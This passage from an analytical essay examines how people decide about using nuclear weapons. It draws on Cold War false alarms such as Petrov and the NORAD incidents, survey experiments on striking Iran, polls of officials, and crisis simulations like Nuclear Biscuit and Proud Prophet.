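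On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII rocket towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket they had launched from that site before. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the warning system seems to have raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects Russian leaders in an emergency, to talk to his commanders. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. It remains unclear how the alarm ended and who ended it. The case is therefore poor evidence about how a president judges a warning,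 though it is good evidence that notice of a launch can fail to get through between friendly governments.

### Whether anyone thought about the consequences

None of the reasons officers gave for rejecting these alarms concerned what a nuclear war would do. Brown and the two senators listed technical anomalies, and Petrov talked about American strategy and Soviet engineering. Chatham House suggests that Petrov may not have consciously weighed the alternatives, because one interpretation came to mind and dominated. Officials investigating a computer fault have little reason to record what people feared, so the absence of fear from their reports doesn't prove much. But a warning officer's job is to say whether an attack is real, and the number of people who would die has no bearing on the answer.

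An officer who understands that a mistaken "yes" could help start a nuclear war should demand strong proof. RFE/RL quotes Petrov telling an interviewer, "I didn't want to make a mistake." He may have been thinking about millions of lives, or he may have had the ordinary caution of an officer who expected questions afterwards. His superiors did question him intensely and later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

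At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him of a missile launch off the coast of Oregon. A radar had actually picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes his report that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

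Brzezinski told Robert Gates, later defense secretary, about his night call, and Gates described it in his memoirs. Odom rang to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and told Odom to make sure that the bombers were taking off. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

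Gates's story is usually attached to the November 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The June date is more likely, since that alarm began in the middle of the night and the broken circuit was turning zeros into twos, which would explain a figure like 2,200. In the story, Brzezinski vividly pictured the consequences but was not reluctant to retaliate. He held off calling the president because he wanted the launch and its targets confirmed. This is one man's memory retold by another, but it does not support the idea that picturing the dead makes a person slower to strike back.

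### A crew that overruled a correct machine

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the shootdown as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

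Operators were therefore right to overrule the machine in the false alarms, but doing so on the Vincennes was disastrous. People's expectations seem to explain the difference better than any general skill at spotting errors. Petrov and the NORAD officers were working in peacetime and did not believe a war was starting. The Vincennes crew were already in a fight, and an approaching aircraft presumably fitted what they feared. They also had a reason to hurry that Petrov lacked, because they could have lost their ship by waiting.

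Someone who always expects no attack will be right about every false alarm, so these cases cannot show whether the same people would have recognised a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same record as Petrov. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for dealing with bad data, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that came just after it.

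### How close any of them came

Only alarms that ended well can be studied, because an alarm that ended in a launch might have left nobody to study it. Russia Matters quotes General Butler, who credited the world's survival to "skill, luck and divine intervention" and suspected that divine intervention played the largest part. The records are also uneven. Podvig warns that documents on Soviet accidents are almost non-existent, so most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The American documents date from the time of the events, but officials wrote some of them to reassure a president who was about to face questions.

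Later accounts tend to be more alarming than documents from the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in November 1979 missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter within two weeks that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces, although ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the command post without him aboard. Brown wanted to reassure Carter but is unlikely to have misled him about something so easy to check.

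Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war during the 1980 alarms. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, said that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis" and that the 1979 and 1980 failures were preventable. These verdicts are compatible, since a diplomatic dispute with Moscow is far less serious than a launch. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to Carter after the 1979 alarm. Policy views probably also affect the argument. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* cites the senators to defend keeping land-based missiles ready to launch, against critics such as the former defense secretary William Perry.

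According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials took too much comfort from how these alarms ended. He argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been in crisis. A test at the same time was plausible. On 15 March 1980, between the two big NORAD alarms, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the early track of one was consistent with an impact in the United States. If that had happened while false missiles were on the screens, the sensors would have detected real missiles too, and the check that settled both NORAD alarms would have taken longer and might have led to the wrong conclusion.

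The sharpest disagreement is over how dangerous Petrov's false alarm was. Blair, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack had begun and had a couple of minutes to decide. Petrov believed that nobody would have challenged him if he had confirmed the attack. Podvig, who had helped to write the admiring account of 2000, now considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The computer's alarm had probably gone to the General Staff automatically, as others did with some regularity, and three command centres above Petrov's had to assess it. If they had all believed it, Soviet leaders would probably have done no more than issue a "preliminary command". This would have opened the channels for a launch order without launching anything, and the leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet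 soil.

Podvig's argument is stronger, because he describes a procedure that the Soviet military had built its forces around, whereas Blair was guessing what frightened leaders would do. But Podvig describes how things should have gone, and leaders can depart from a plan. An incident from the mid-1970s suggests how far individual officers could be relied on to catch an error. A technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Officers at all but one recognised the order as a mistake, and those at the other put their unit on alert.

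Both human judgement and procedure therefore deserve some credit. In 1979 and 1980 the procedure supplied a second source of information and several people to look at it, and almost any competent officer would then have reached the right answer. Petrov had less information and had to rely more on his own judgement, which fits the warning in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) that automation is brittle and lacks people's ability to see events in context. But because Soviet practice was to wait for explosions, the consequences of a worse guess would probably have been much less serious than a war.

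That protection depends on a policy that governments can change. Blair argued that the American safeguards grew weaker in the late 1970s, when planners built launching under attack into the war plan. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, before any has landed. Podvig suspects that the declaration is partly meant to keep adversaries guessing, and that the underlying procedure has not changed much. If the procedure has changed, there will be fewer people and less time to correct a Russian officer who misjudges a satellite warning than there were in Petrov's case.

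## How people weigh nuclear deaths in survey experiments

Unlike an officer judging a warning, whoever decides about a strike has to weigh some people's deaths against others'. Researchers have put that choice to members of the public, and sometimes to officials, in survey experiments. They write a story about a crisis, change one detail, such as the number of deaths, and give each participant one version at random. If the groups answer differently, the changed detail is the likely reason. The researchers state the consequences of each option in the story, so participants do not need to know anything about nuclear weapons. Their answers mainly show how they weigh outcomes that somebody else has worked out.

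### A choice modelled on Hiroshima

Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945, but only 46 per cent called it the right thing to do in a 2015 poll. One possible reason for the fall is what Nina Tannenwald calls the "nuclear taboo", a shared norm against using nuclear weapons. But the polls had never made people choose between the bomb and an invasion that would kill American soldiers. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) gave survey respondents that choice.

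In July 2015 two political scientists showed a representative sample of Americans a news story in which Iran attacks a US warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. According to Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017), the war in the story has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can invade, which would probably kill 20,000 more, or bomb a major Iranian city to force a surrender. Depending on the version, the bombing is a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

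About 56 per cent preferred the smaller nuclear strike to the invasion and about 48 per cent preferred the larger one, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Support fell by only eight points, although the larger strike would kill twenty times as many people. In both cases around 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. Newspapers usually quote the finding that 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians. That figure measures approval of the president's decision, so it includes people who would have chosen the invasion themselves but would back the president anyway. The preference figures are a better guide to what people would do if the decision were theirs.

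Another version let respondents choose a deal in which Iran would surrender if its supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, could stay on as a spiritual figure without political power and could not be prosecuted for war crimes. This copied the assurances about the emperor that the United States gave Japan in 1945. Preble reports that 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent still preferred to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon. A wish to save American soldiers cannot explain the second group's choice, since the deal would have saved them too. Sagan and Valentino found that people who believed in retribution were more likely to support the strike, and that a large majority of its supporters said the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government.

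### Changing the price

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues reran the scenario and varied the number of deaths on both sides. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on how people react to mass death. His co-author Daniel Post formerly ran the training of nuclear strike advisers at US Strategic Command.

In the autumn of 2024, researchers recruited 2,957 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each participant read one of fourteen versions of a story about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win in any case. In some versions, continuing the war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American soldiers. Others gave no number and mentioned only political tension and public opposition at home. For each of these six conditions, one group could choose a nuclear strike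 that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and another group could choose one that would kill 2 million. Either strike would end the war sooner and prevent any further American deaths. In the remaining two versions, the strike only cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000.

Support for the strike killing 100,000 people rose from 13.8 per cent when the story mentioned no American deaths to 50 per cent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For the strike killing 2 million, it rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. The two strikes were about equally popular until 8,000 soldiers were at risk, and above that level support for the larger one changed little. About 70 per cent of all choices were still to continue the ground war. *Risky Business*, a commentary on the study published by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risk, wrongly states that the smaller strike was the most common choice throughout.

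These answers are easier to compare as the number of civilians killed for each soldier saved. More than a fifth of participants accepted killing 2 million people to save 100 soldiers, or 20,000 civilians per soldier. Half accepted killing 100,000 to save 40,000 soldiers, or two and a half civilians per soldier. The ratio fell by a factor of 8,000 while support rose by about thirty percentage points. Each person at first answered at only one ratio, so this pattern doesn't require any individual to be inconsistent. But it means that a sizeable minority would accept almost any number of foreign deaths, and that about half would refuse even on the terms most favourable to the strike.

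### Numbers that stop registering

Slovic and colleagues attribute part of this to psychic numbing, the tendency for concern to grow far more slowly than the number of lives at stake. They borrow a curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of choice under risk, in which each further loss hurts a little less than the one before. If distress grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, 2 million deaths would feel about four and a half times as bad as 100,000, although they are twenty times as many.

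The curve also predicts that people will support the strike less when many soldiers would die anyway. On the square-root scale, preventing 8,000 deaths when only 8,000 people are at risk removes about 89 units of distress, while reducing 20,000 deaths to 12,000 saves just as many people but removes only about 32. The team included the two extra versions of the story to test this, and support was indeed lower in them. Numbing may not be the only reason, since a strike that leaves 12,000 soldiers to die could also look like a failure.

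The similar support for the two strikes is weaker evidence of numbing, because someone who thinks it is always wrong to bomb a city will reject both, and someone who wants Iran destroyed will accept both. Many participants did consider the numbers, but as ratios. One wrote that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans "is ok" but that 2 million was not acceptable.

If numbing affects presidents as it seems to affect survey participants, the casualty figures in Blair's one-minute briefing might do little to help a president distinguish a terrible option from one twenty times worse, at least when the president hears the figures one at a time. Slovic and colleagues want the people who prepare such briefings to make the harm vivid with simulations and personal accounts.

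### The soldiers come first

The team also thinks people use their immediate feelings to judge how good or bad an option is, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Slovic and Lin (2020) argue that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons. In the Iran story, the wish to protect the troops seems to be the feeling that matters most. It is reasonable for support to rise with the number of soldiers saved, but the difference between about 14 per cent support when the story left out American deaths and above 20 per cent with just 100 soldiers at risk needs explaining. The team ran the version without American deaths about five weeks after the others, so some of that gap could come from a change in the news or in who signed up.

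Women's answers fit this explanation. Women supported both strikes more often than men in all ten versions of the story where between 100 and 40,000 soldiers were at risk and a strike would save them all. When the story didn't say how many soldiers were at risk, men were more willing to strike. Women who backed a strike were more likely than men who did to describe their preference as slight, and their comments suggest that they disliked bombing civilians but wanted to save the soldiers.

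An adviser who opens with expected American losses could therefore move a president towards a nuclear strike without saying anything false or recommending the strike, even if the losses are small and the United States is going to win the war.

### What else is on the menu

Later in the same survey, all participants learned that planners had revised the bombing plan and could now aim at either of two places in the city. One strike would kill 100,000 people and the other 2 million. Participants then chose again, among the two strikes and the ground war.

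| Strike first offered | Chose it over the ground war | Then chose 100,000 deaths | Then chose 2 million deaths | Total for nuclear use, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, adding the smaller one as an option raised total support for nuclear use from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent. Nearly a fifth of those who had started out against bombing, 169 people, switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One of them said 100,000 deaths was so much better than 2 million that "it's kind of like a bargain".

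Scientific American, reporting on the study before publication, called this a decoy effect. A decoy is an option added to make another one look good, like a medium popcorn priced just below the large. The published paper drops that label for this group because the option the researchers added was the better one. In the group where the larger strike could have worked as a decoy, it mostly did not. Support for the smaller strike fell slightly after the larger one appeared, because some people switched to it and others went back to the ground war.

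Some of the rise to 40 per cent reflects consistent preferences. A person can think that 2 million deaths are too many to save 20,000 soldiers but that 100,000 are not, and so accept the smaller strike when it is offered. Among people who saw the smaller strike first, 31.6 per cent chose it. By that measure, this view accounts for about four of the twelve points.

The remaining eight points are harder to defend. At the second choice both groups had the same three options, and which strike they had seen first was random, yet 40.0 per cent of one group and 32.2 per cent of the other chose a nuclear attack. People who had been thinking about 2 million deaths seem to have found 100,000 easier to accept. Part of the gap might instead come from the other group sticking to an answer it had already given to nearly the same question. In either case, the order of the options changed people's answers,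 although it had no bearing on the effects of any strike.

Seeing both strikes side by side also had the opposite effect on a few people. Of the participants who had chosen a strike, 59 decided against bombing altogether, and some said that seeing so many deaths had made them reconsider.

These results suggest that a president briefed first on the largest ready-made strike option would be more likely to order a small strike than a president briefed only on the small one. Smaller options would probably make any strike less deadly, but they could also make a strike more likely. Slovic and colleagues recommend that every menu include real non-nuclear options.

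The political scientist Sharon Weiner tested whether people are more likely to decline a nuclear launch when that option is stated. By Scientific American's account, some participants chose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others could also choose not to launch. More people declined when they saw that option, and many of them would apparently have picked the least deadly strike otherwise. Weiner concludes that people under pressure may not think of refusing unless somebody mentions it. Her result deserves some caution because Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, still lists the paper as an unpublished manuscript. But mentioning the option would take an adviser only a few seconds. During a missile warning, the equivalent would be telling the president plainly that it is possible to wait.

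The adviser might eventually be a machine, or rely on one to prepare the list. Slovic and colleagues want decision aids that account for the limits of human thinking, but a workshop report by the European Leadership Network (2026) warns that such systems can introduce new biases.

### Who is doing the weighing

Sagan and Valentino noticed that supporters of the death penalty were more willing to use nuclear weapons. Slovic and colleagues followed up with eight questions about the death penalty, belief in Hell, abortion, guns, closing the southern border, Confederate monuments, whether some people deserve to suffer, and whether the country needs a mighty leader to destroy "sinfulness". They gave one point for each punitive answer. People with five or more points were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people with none or one. More than 40 per cent of the high scorers would have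 used a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers.

The score also accounts for most of the gap between the parties. Overall, 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats chose the strike killing 100,000 people, but among high scorers the figures were 46.9 and 46.7 per cent. The authors conclude that the difference is more psychological than political. That goes a little too far, because several of the eight questions concern issues that American parties argue about, so the score partly measures party affiliation. Only 13 low-scoring Republicans and 45 high-scoring Democrats answered about the smaller strike, which is too few for precise comparisons.

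Whatever the score measures, people who read identical facts gave very different answers depending on views they held before the crisis. This matters a great deal when one person has sole authority to use nuclear weapons. Asked whether anything could limit his power abroad, Donald Trump named his own mind as "the only thing that can stop me", according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. Post told NTI that sole presidential authority has little benefit when a decision is not urgent, and that procedures could at least require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council before using nuclear weapons first. Consultation would help most if some advisers did not share the president's outlook, but no procedure can guarantee that.

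### Whether officials answer differently

Most of these experiments use members of the public, who will never make the decision. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed people closer to government: 103 members of the British parliament, and 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy jobs. They asked each to act as national security adviser to the president or the prime minister.

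In the first story, Iran attacks American or British bases with nerve gas despite a warning that this would bring a nuclear response, killing about 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. Military leaders offer either a nuclear strike on Iranian military sites, which has a high chance of destroying the chemical weapons but would cause significant collateral damage, or a conventional strike, which has a moderate chance and would cause less damage. The researchers varied only public opinion, telling some participants that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response and others that 81 per cent opposed it.

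| Sample | Likely to advise a nuclear strike: public opposed / in favour | Thought the leader likely to prefer one: public opposed / in favour |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% / 57% | 48% / 67% |
| UK government employees | 26% / 42% | 37% / 59% |
| UK members of parliament | 19% / 35% | 23% / 36% |

Public support raised willingness to advise a nuclear strike by 16 to 23 points. The result for members of parliament just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance, probably because so few took part, and the shift in what they expected the prime minister to do could easily be due to chance. In every group, more people expected their leader to want a nuclear strike than would have advised one themselves. An adviser who assumes the leader already leans towards a strike might argue against it less firmly or work harder to stop it, and the survey cannot show which.

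A second story had North Korea using nuclear weapons first, against an American or British naval force and the South Korean port of Busan. Public opinion changed participants' willingness to advise a nuclear reply by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. Participants were more willing to use nuclear weapons in this story to begin with. Other considerations probably outweigh public opinion once an enemy has used nuclear weapons.

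Other studies find that elites are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found American military officers and strategists significantly less willing to use them than ordinary citizens. He attributes this to knowledge and to how much people have thought about the subject, since well-informed members of the public gave answers closer to the officers'. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, also report substantial gaps. The share of presidential advisers who would bomb an Iranian city to save 40,000 soldiers is therefore probably lower than the 50 per cent found among the public.

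British members of parliament were the least willing group in the nerve gas story, but the poll still swayed them about as much as it swayed British officials. Smetana and colleagues cite a similar result from a conventional case, in which serving American officers were 15 points more likely to support operations in Somalia when the public was in favour. Their own experiment varied public opinion but not the strike options, so it did not test whether officials would find a smaller strike more acceptable after hearing about a larger one.

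In June 2025, during Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 750 veterans and serving members of the US military whether they would obey an order to take part in a nuclear attack on a city. According to *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority*, 44 per cent said they would obey and 42 per cent said they would refuse. Many of the rest said it would depend, for instance on whether an enemy had used nuclear weapons first. A launch order names no city, so a crew member who would refuse to attack one might never learn that they had been ordered to.

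### Whether describing the effects changes minds

The stories in these experiments describe the dead in a sentence or two. Smetana and colleagues report that Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found less support for a nuclear strike among people who read a vivid description of the aftermath of the explosion. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, published by the campaign group World Beyond War, summarises what appears to be the same work. It reports that this held in two experiments and that stating the risk of retaliation also lowered support. People were more willing to back a strike when it was the president's decision than when it was their own. This matches Sagan and Valentino's survey, in which more people approved of a strike than preferred one.

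Ethical reminders seem to have a similar effect. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran scenario and found that support for a saturation attack on the city fell when they reminded people of the rules against targeting civilians. Researchers on that replication wrote in an article, reprinted in the Iranian newspaper Iran Daily, that support dropped dramatically even when they changed the question's format slightly. These results weaken the claim that most Americans would accept a nuclear attack on a city, but they also mean that people's aversion to such an attack depends on what somebody happens to mention.

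Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025), in *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons*, used software to sort by main theme the reasons participants in the 2024 survey wrote after their second choice. For 23 per cent, the main theme was that a nuclear attack invites others, and almost 99 per cent of this group chose the ground war. Another 23 per cent wrote mainly that killing innocent people is wrong, and 94 per cent of them also chose the ground war. Of those who put American lives first, 84 per cent chose the smaller strike. Support for the strike killing 2 million people was highest, at 27 per cent, among those who wrote about payback.

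The people who thought about what would happen after the strike were the least willing to order it. They may already have opposed nuclear weapons and found the reason afterwards, so the experiments with vivid descriptions are better evidence that information itself changes minds. But those experiments measure a change within one questionnaire, whereas a president would have to remember the description months or years later, while on the phone with the head of Strategic Command.

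### From a questionnaire to a real war

Participants in the 2024 survey were paid volunteers from Prolific. They were mostly well educated, and only about 3 per cent were independents because the researchers had asked for equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The results therefore don't estimate the share of all Americans who would use a nuclear weapon. The differences between versions are more trustworthy because participants were assigned to versions at random, except for the late version without troop numbers.

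Critics often conclude that survey answers about nuclear deaths mean little because no one actually dies. Sagan and Valentino argued that surveys probably understate what people would accept in a real war, because a questionnaire cannot recreate the anger and urgency of 1945. Real decisions could differ from survey answers in either direction, since anger might make people harsher and responsibility for the deaths might make them more careful.

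The historical record supports the critics, since American presidents did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam despite heavy losses. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to memories of Hiroshima, fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union and China, and concern for America's reputation. They worry that some of these restraints have since faded.

The 2026 war with Iran partly tested the scenario used in these experiments. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) found Americans reluctant to risk ground troops, as the experiments assume, but also troubled by actions that would kill more Iranian civilians. They blamed Washington as much as Tehran for the war. In Sagan and Valentino's scenario, Iran indisputably attacks first, which probably makes retribution easier to justify than in many real wars. The poll was not about nuclear weapons,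 so it cannot show how many people would have supported using them.

The most serious weakness of these experiments is that the story guarantees its outcomes. In most versions, the bomb ends the war and saves every remaining soldier, the death toll is known in advance, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A real president would have to guess at all of this, and much of what held earlier presidents back was fear of consequences that the story rules out. The experiments are therefore most useful for understanding a first strike on a weaker country by a leader who is confident of the result. They are less useful for understanding how a president would respond to a missile warning, with minutes to decide and no guarantee that the missiles were real. Crisis simulations come closer to reproducing that situation.

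## What people do in simulated nuclear crises

The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation in which one person plays the American president during a missile warning. Sharon Weiner, who tested the effect of offering people a choice not to launch, built it with Moritz Kütt, a disarmament researcher at the University of Hamburg. They named it after the card that carries the president's launch codes and based the scenario partly on interviews with former officials. Unlike survey respondents, who can reread the scenario and think it over, participants have to cope with a siren, a countdown and several voices at once.

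### Inside the virtual bunker

Borger's Guardian article *15 minutes to save the world* (2021) describes a session from the player's side. It begins in the Oval Office, where a muted television is reporting Russian troop movements. When a siren sounds, an officer leads the player, as president, to a hidden lift and down to an underground situation room. A voice says sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia. Warning teams have high confidence that the missiles are heading for the United States, most likely for the silos in the north-west, and expect them to kill about 2 million Americans. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer says helicopters are on the way, and the national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general from Strategic Command points to a clock, which gave Borger 12 minutes and 44 seconds, and warns that when it reaches zero "we will lose our entire ICBM force", meaning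 the long-range missiles in the silos.

A military aide then lays out three options on paper, none of which is to wait. The first is a "limited counterforce" strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million Russians. The second is a full-scale version of that strike, which would kill 10 to 25 million. The third adds the Russian leadership and war industries as targets and would kill 30 to 45 million.

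Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning. The aides said nobody could know for sure, and the national security adviser, who had arrived by then, remembered reading in the daily brief that the warning network had repelled one. Another aide asked how the president could face the country after failing to respond. Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons, but only after the first missiles had landed and proved the attack was real. The simulation ends when an aide displays the launch codes, so players never see what their order does.

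The figures on the desk give little reason to launch quickly. No option would save the 2 million Americans, because the missiles that would kill them are already in the air. Russia has only about 300 long-range land-based missiles, so most of the silos that the first option targets would be empty. Launching at once would mainly save the American silo missiles, whereas waiting protects against a false alarm. If "high confidence" leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the warning is wrong, a president who immediately launches the smallest strike runs that same risk of killing at least 5 million people and starting a nuclear war by mistake. Some people would still launch, perhaps because they think deterrence depends on never hesitating, but players had most of the numbers they needed to make this comparison.

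### How many people launched

Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations, in which researchers record how people behave under standard conditions without comparing different versions.

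Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that "only very few decided not to respond" and that the great majority had picked one of the three options. Riles says in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, often escalating the conflict, even when warned that the alarm might be false. Another reported figure is 90 per cent of 79 participants.

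Kütt's description fits 90 per cent better than two-thirds, but it covered only the sessions held up to then. Riles gives no sample size and does not say whether the figure covers all three parts of the study. The accounts may also be based on different ways of counting. Borger ordered a strike but made it wait for proof, and a researcher could reasonably count that either as a launch or as a refusal to launch on warning. The time allowed for the decision may have differed too, since Riles describes seven minutes and Borger had almost thirteen. The transcripts for *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) are in a public archive and cover what participants did and what they said in interviews afterwards, so other researchers can check the count. Until someone publishes such a check, the safest statement is that a clear majority launched.

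Many other people have tried the simulation at demonstrations, including officials at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020. News reports often present their reactions alongside the study. According to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*, members of Congress from both parties and more than thirty senior staff tried it in January 2022. Richard Burt, a former arms control negotiator, said that people "come out a changed person". That is a fair description of an upsetting fifteen minutes, but it is little evidence of what Burt or anyone else chose.

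Weiner told Borger that participants felt uncertain and wished they knew more, but also felt pressure to decide. She thought some had picked an option simply because they wanted it to be over. According to Riles, Weiner also found that people fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and tried harder to protect military assets than human lives. The briefing encourages this focus on military assets, because the general describes the deadline as the moment when the country loses its missiles. A player who accepts that as the problem will see all three options as solutions.

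In a summary for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers write that their results cast doubt on how far any president would decide rationally. Weiner went further in a 2025 lecture, arguing that emotion and intuition dominate and that people may form their preferences on the spot (Program on Science and Global Security, 2025). The launch figures alone cannot establish this, because someone who had always believed in retaliation would also launch. Her survey on the option not to launch is better evidence, since someone with a settled view would not need to see that option listed. The public summaries of the virtual-reality experiment omit what it varied, so they cannot show which features of the bunker led people to launch.

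### What leaders and officials did in exercises

Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Other presidents occasionally joined tabletop discussions but more often sent a stand-in. In March 1982, during an exercise called Ivy League, the former secretary of state William Rogers played the president while Ronald Reagan watched. Thomas Reed, the White House official in charge of the briefing, recalled in *At the Abyss* (2004) that red dots marking Soviet nuclear explosions spread across a map of the United States until they covered it.

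General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet war planner, described a 1972 exercise to American interviewers in the early 1990s (Hines and colleagues, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, 1995). Briefers told the Soviet leadership that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and leave the armed forces with a thousandth of their strength. The exercise then called for Leonid Brezhnev to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich said that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand trembled, and that he asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, several times whether this was really only an exercise.

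This is one general's memory from about twenty years later, but it is some of the best evidence that a leader's knowledge of the consequences can affect him physically as he acts. It does not show what Brezhnev would have done in a real attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski also pictured the dead during his night call, and he wanted to hit back. Brezhnev had just heard about the destruction of his country, but he knew that no American missiles were coming, and he was frightened that his own missiles might be real.

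The American game Proud Prophet, in June 1983, involved about 200 people and lasted roughly two weeks. Paul Bracken, a specialist in strategy, describes it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, took part in secret, and the players used real war plans. They tested ideas then popular in Washington, including small nuclear strikes meant to show resolve and persuade the Soviet side to stop. The team playing the Soviet Union treated these strikes as an attack on the nation and responded with a huge attack, and the American side did the same. By Bracken's account, the first exchanges in the game killed half a billion people, and at least as many more would have died from radiation and hunger.

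Bracken says the game discredited limited nuclear war among the officials who played it. Much of the official report is still secret, so outsiders have to rely heavily on his account. Americans played the Soviet side, and they could only guess how Soviet leaders would respond to a small strike.

Political scientist Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines a much larger set of games, using declassified records of 26 Cold War crisis games played by American officials, officers and outside experts. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not the enemy had them. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of research on why states have not used nuclear weapons, separates explanations based on fear of retaliation from those based on moral limits. Pauly's result for enemies without nuclear weapons suggests that fear of retaliation is only part of the reason,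 although players might still have worried about what the Soviet Union would do for an ally. The players could also have been more cautious than in a real crisis because colleagues were watching and they knew that a full nuclear exchange would probably end the game.

### Why players hold back in one setting and launch in another

| Simulation | Who decided | The decision | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
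| Pauly's 26 games | Teams of officials, officers and experts | Whether to use nuclear weapons first | Long enough for discussion | Reluctant |
| Soviet exercise, 1972 | Brezhnev | Whether to press the button for a test launch | Unknown | Visible distress |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Senior officials and large teams | Whether to use a few weapons, then how to reply | About two weeks | Escalation to general nuclear war |
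| Nuclear Biscuit, 2021 | One student or policy professional at a time | Whether to retaliate on a warning | About 7 to 15 minutes | Most launched |

Pauly's players and the people in the virtual bunker differed in so many ways that the results alone don't establish why they chose differently. Other evidence helps clarify the effects of some of these differences.

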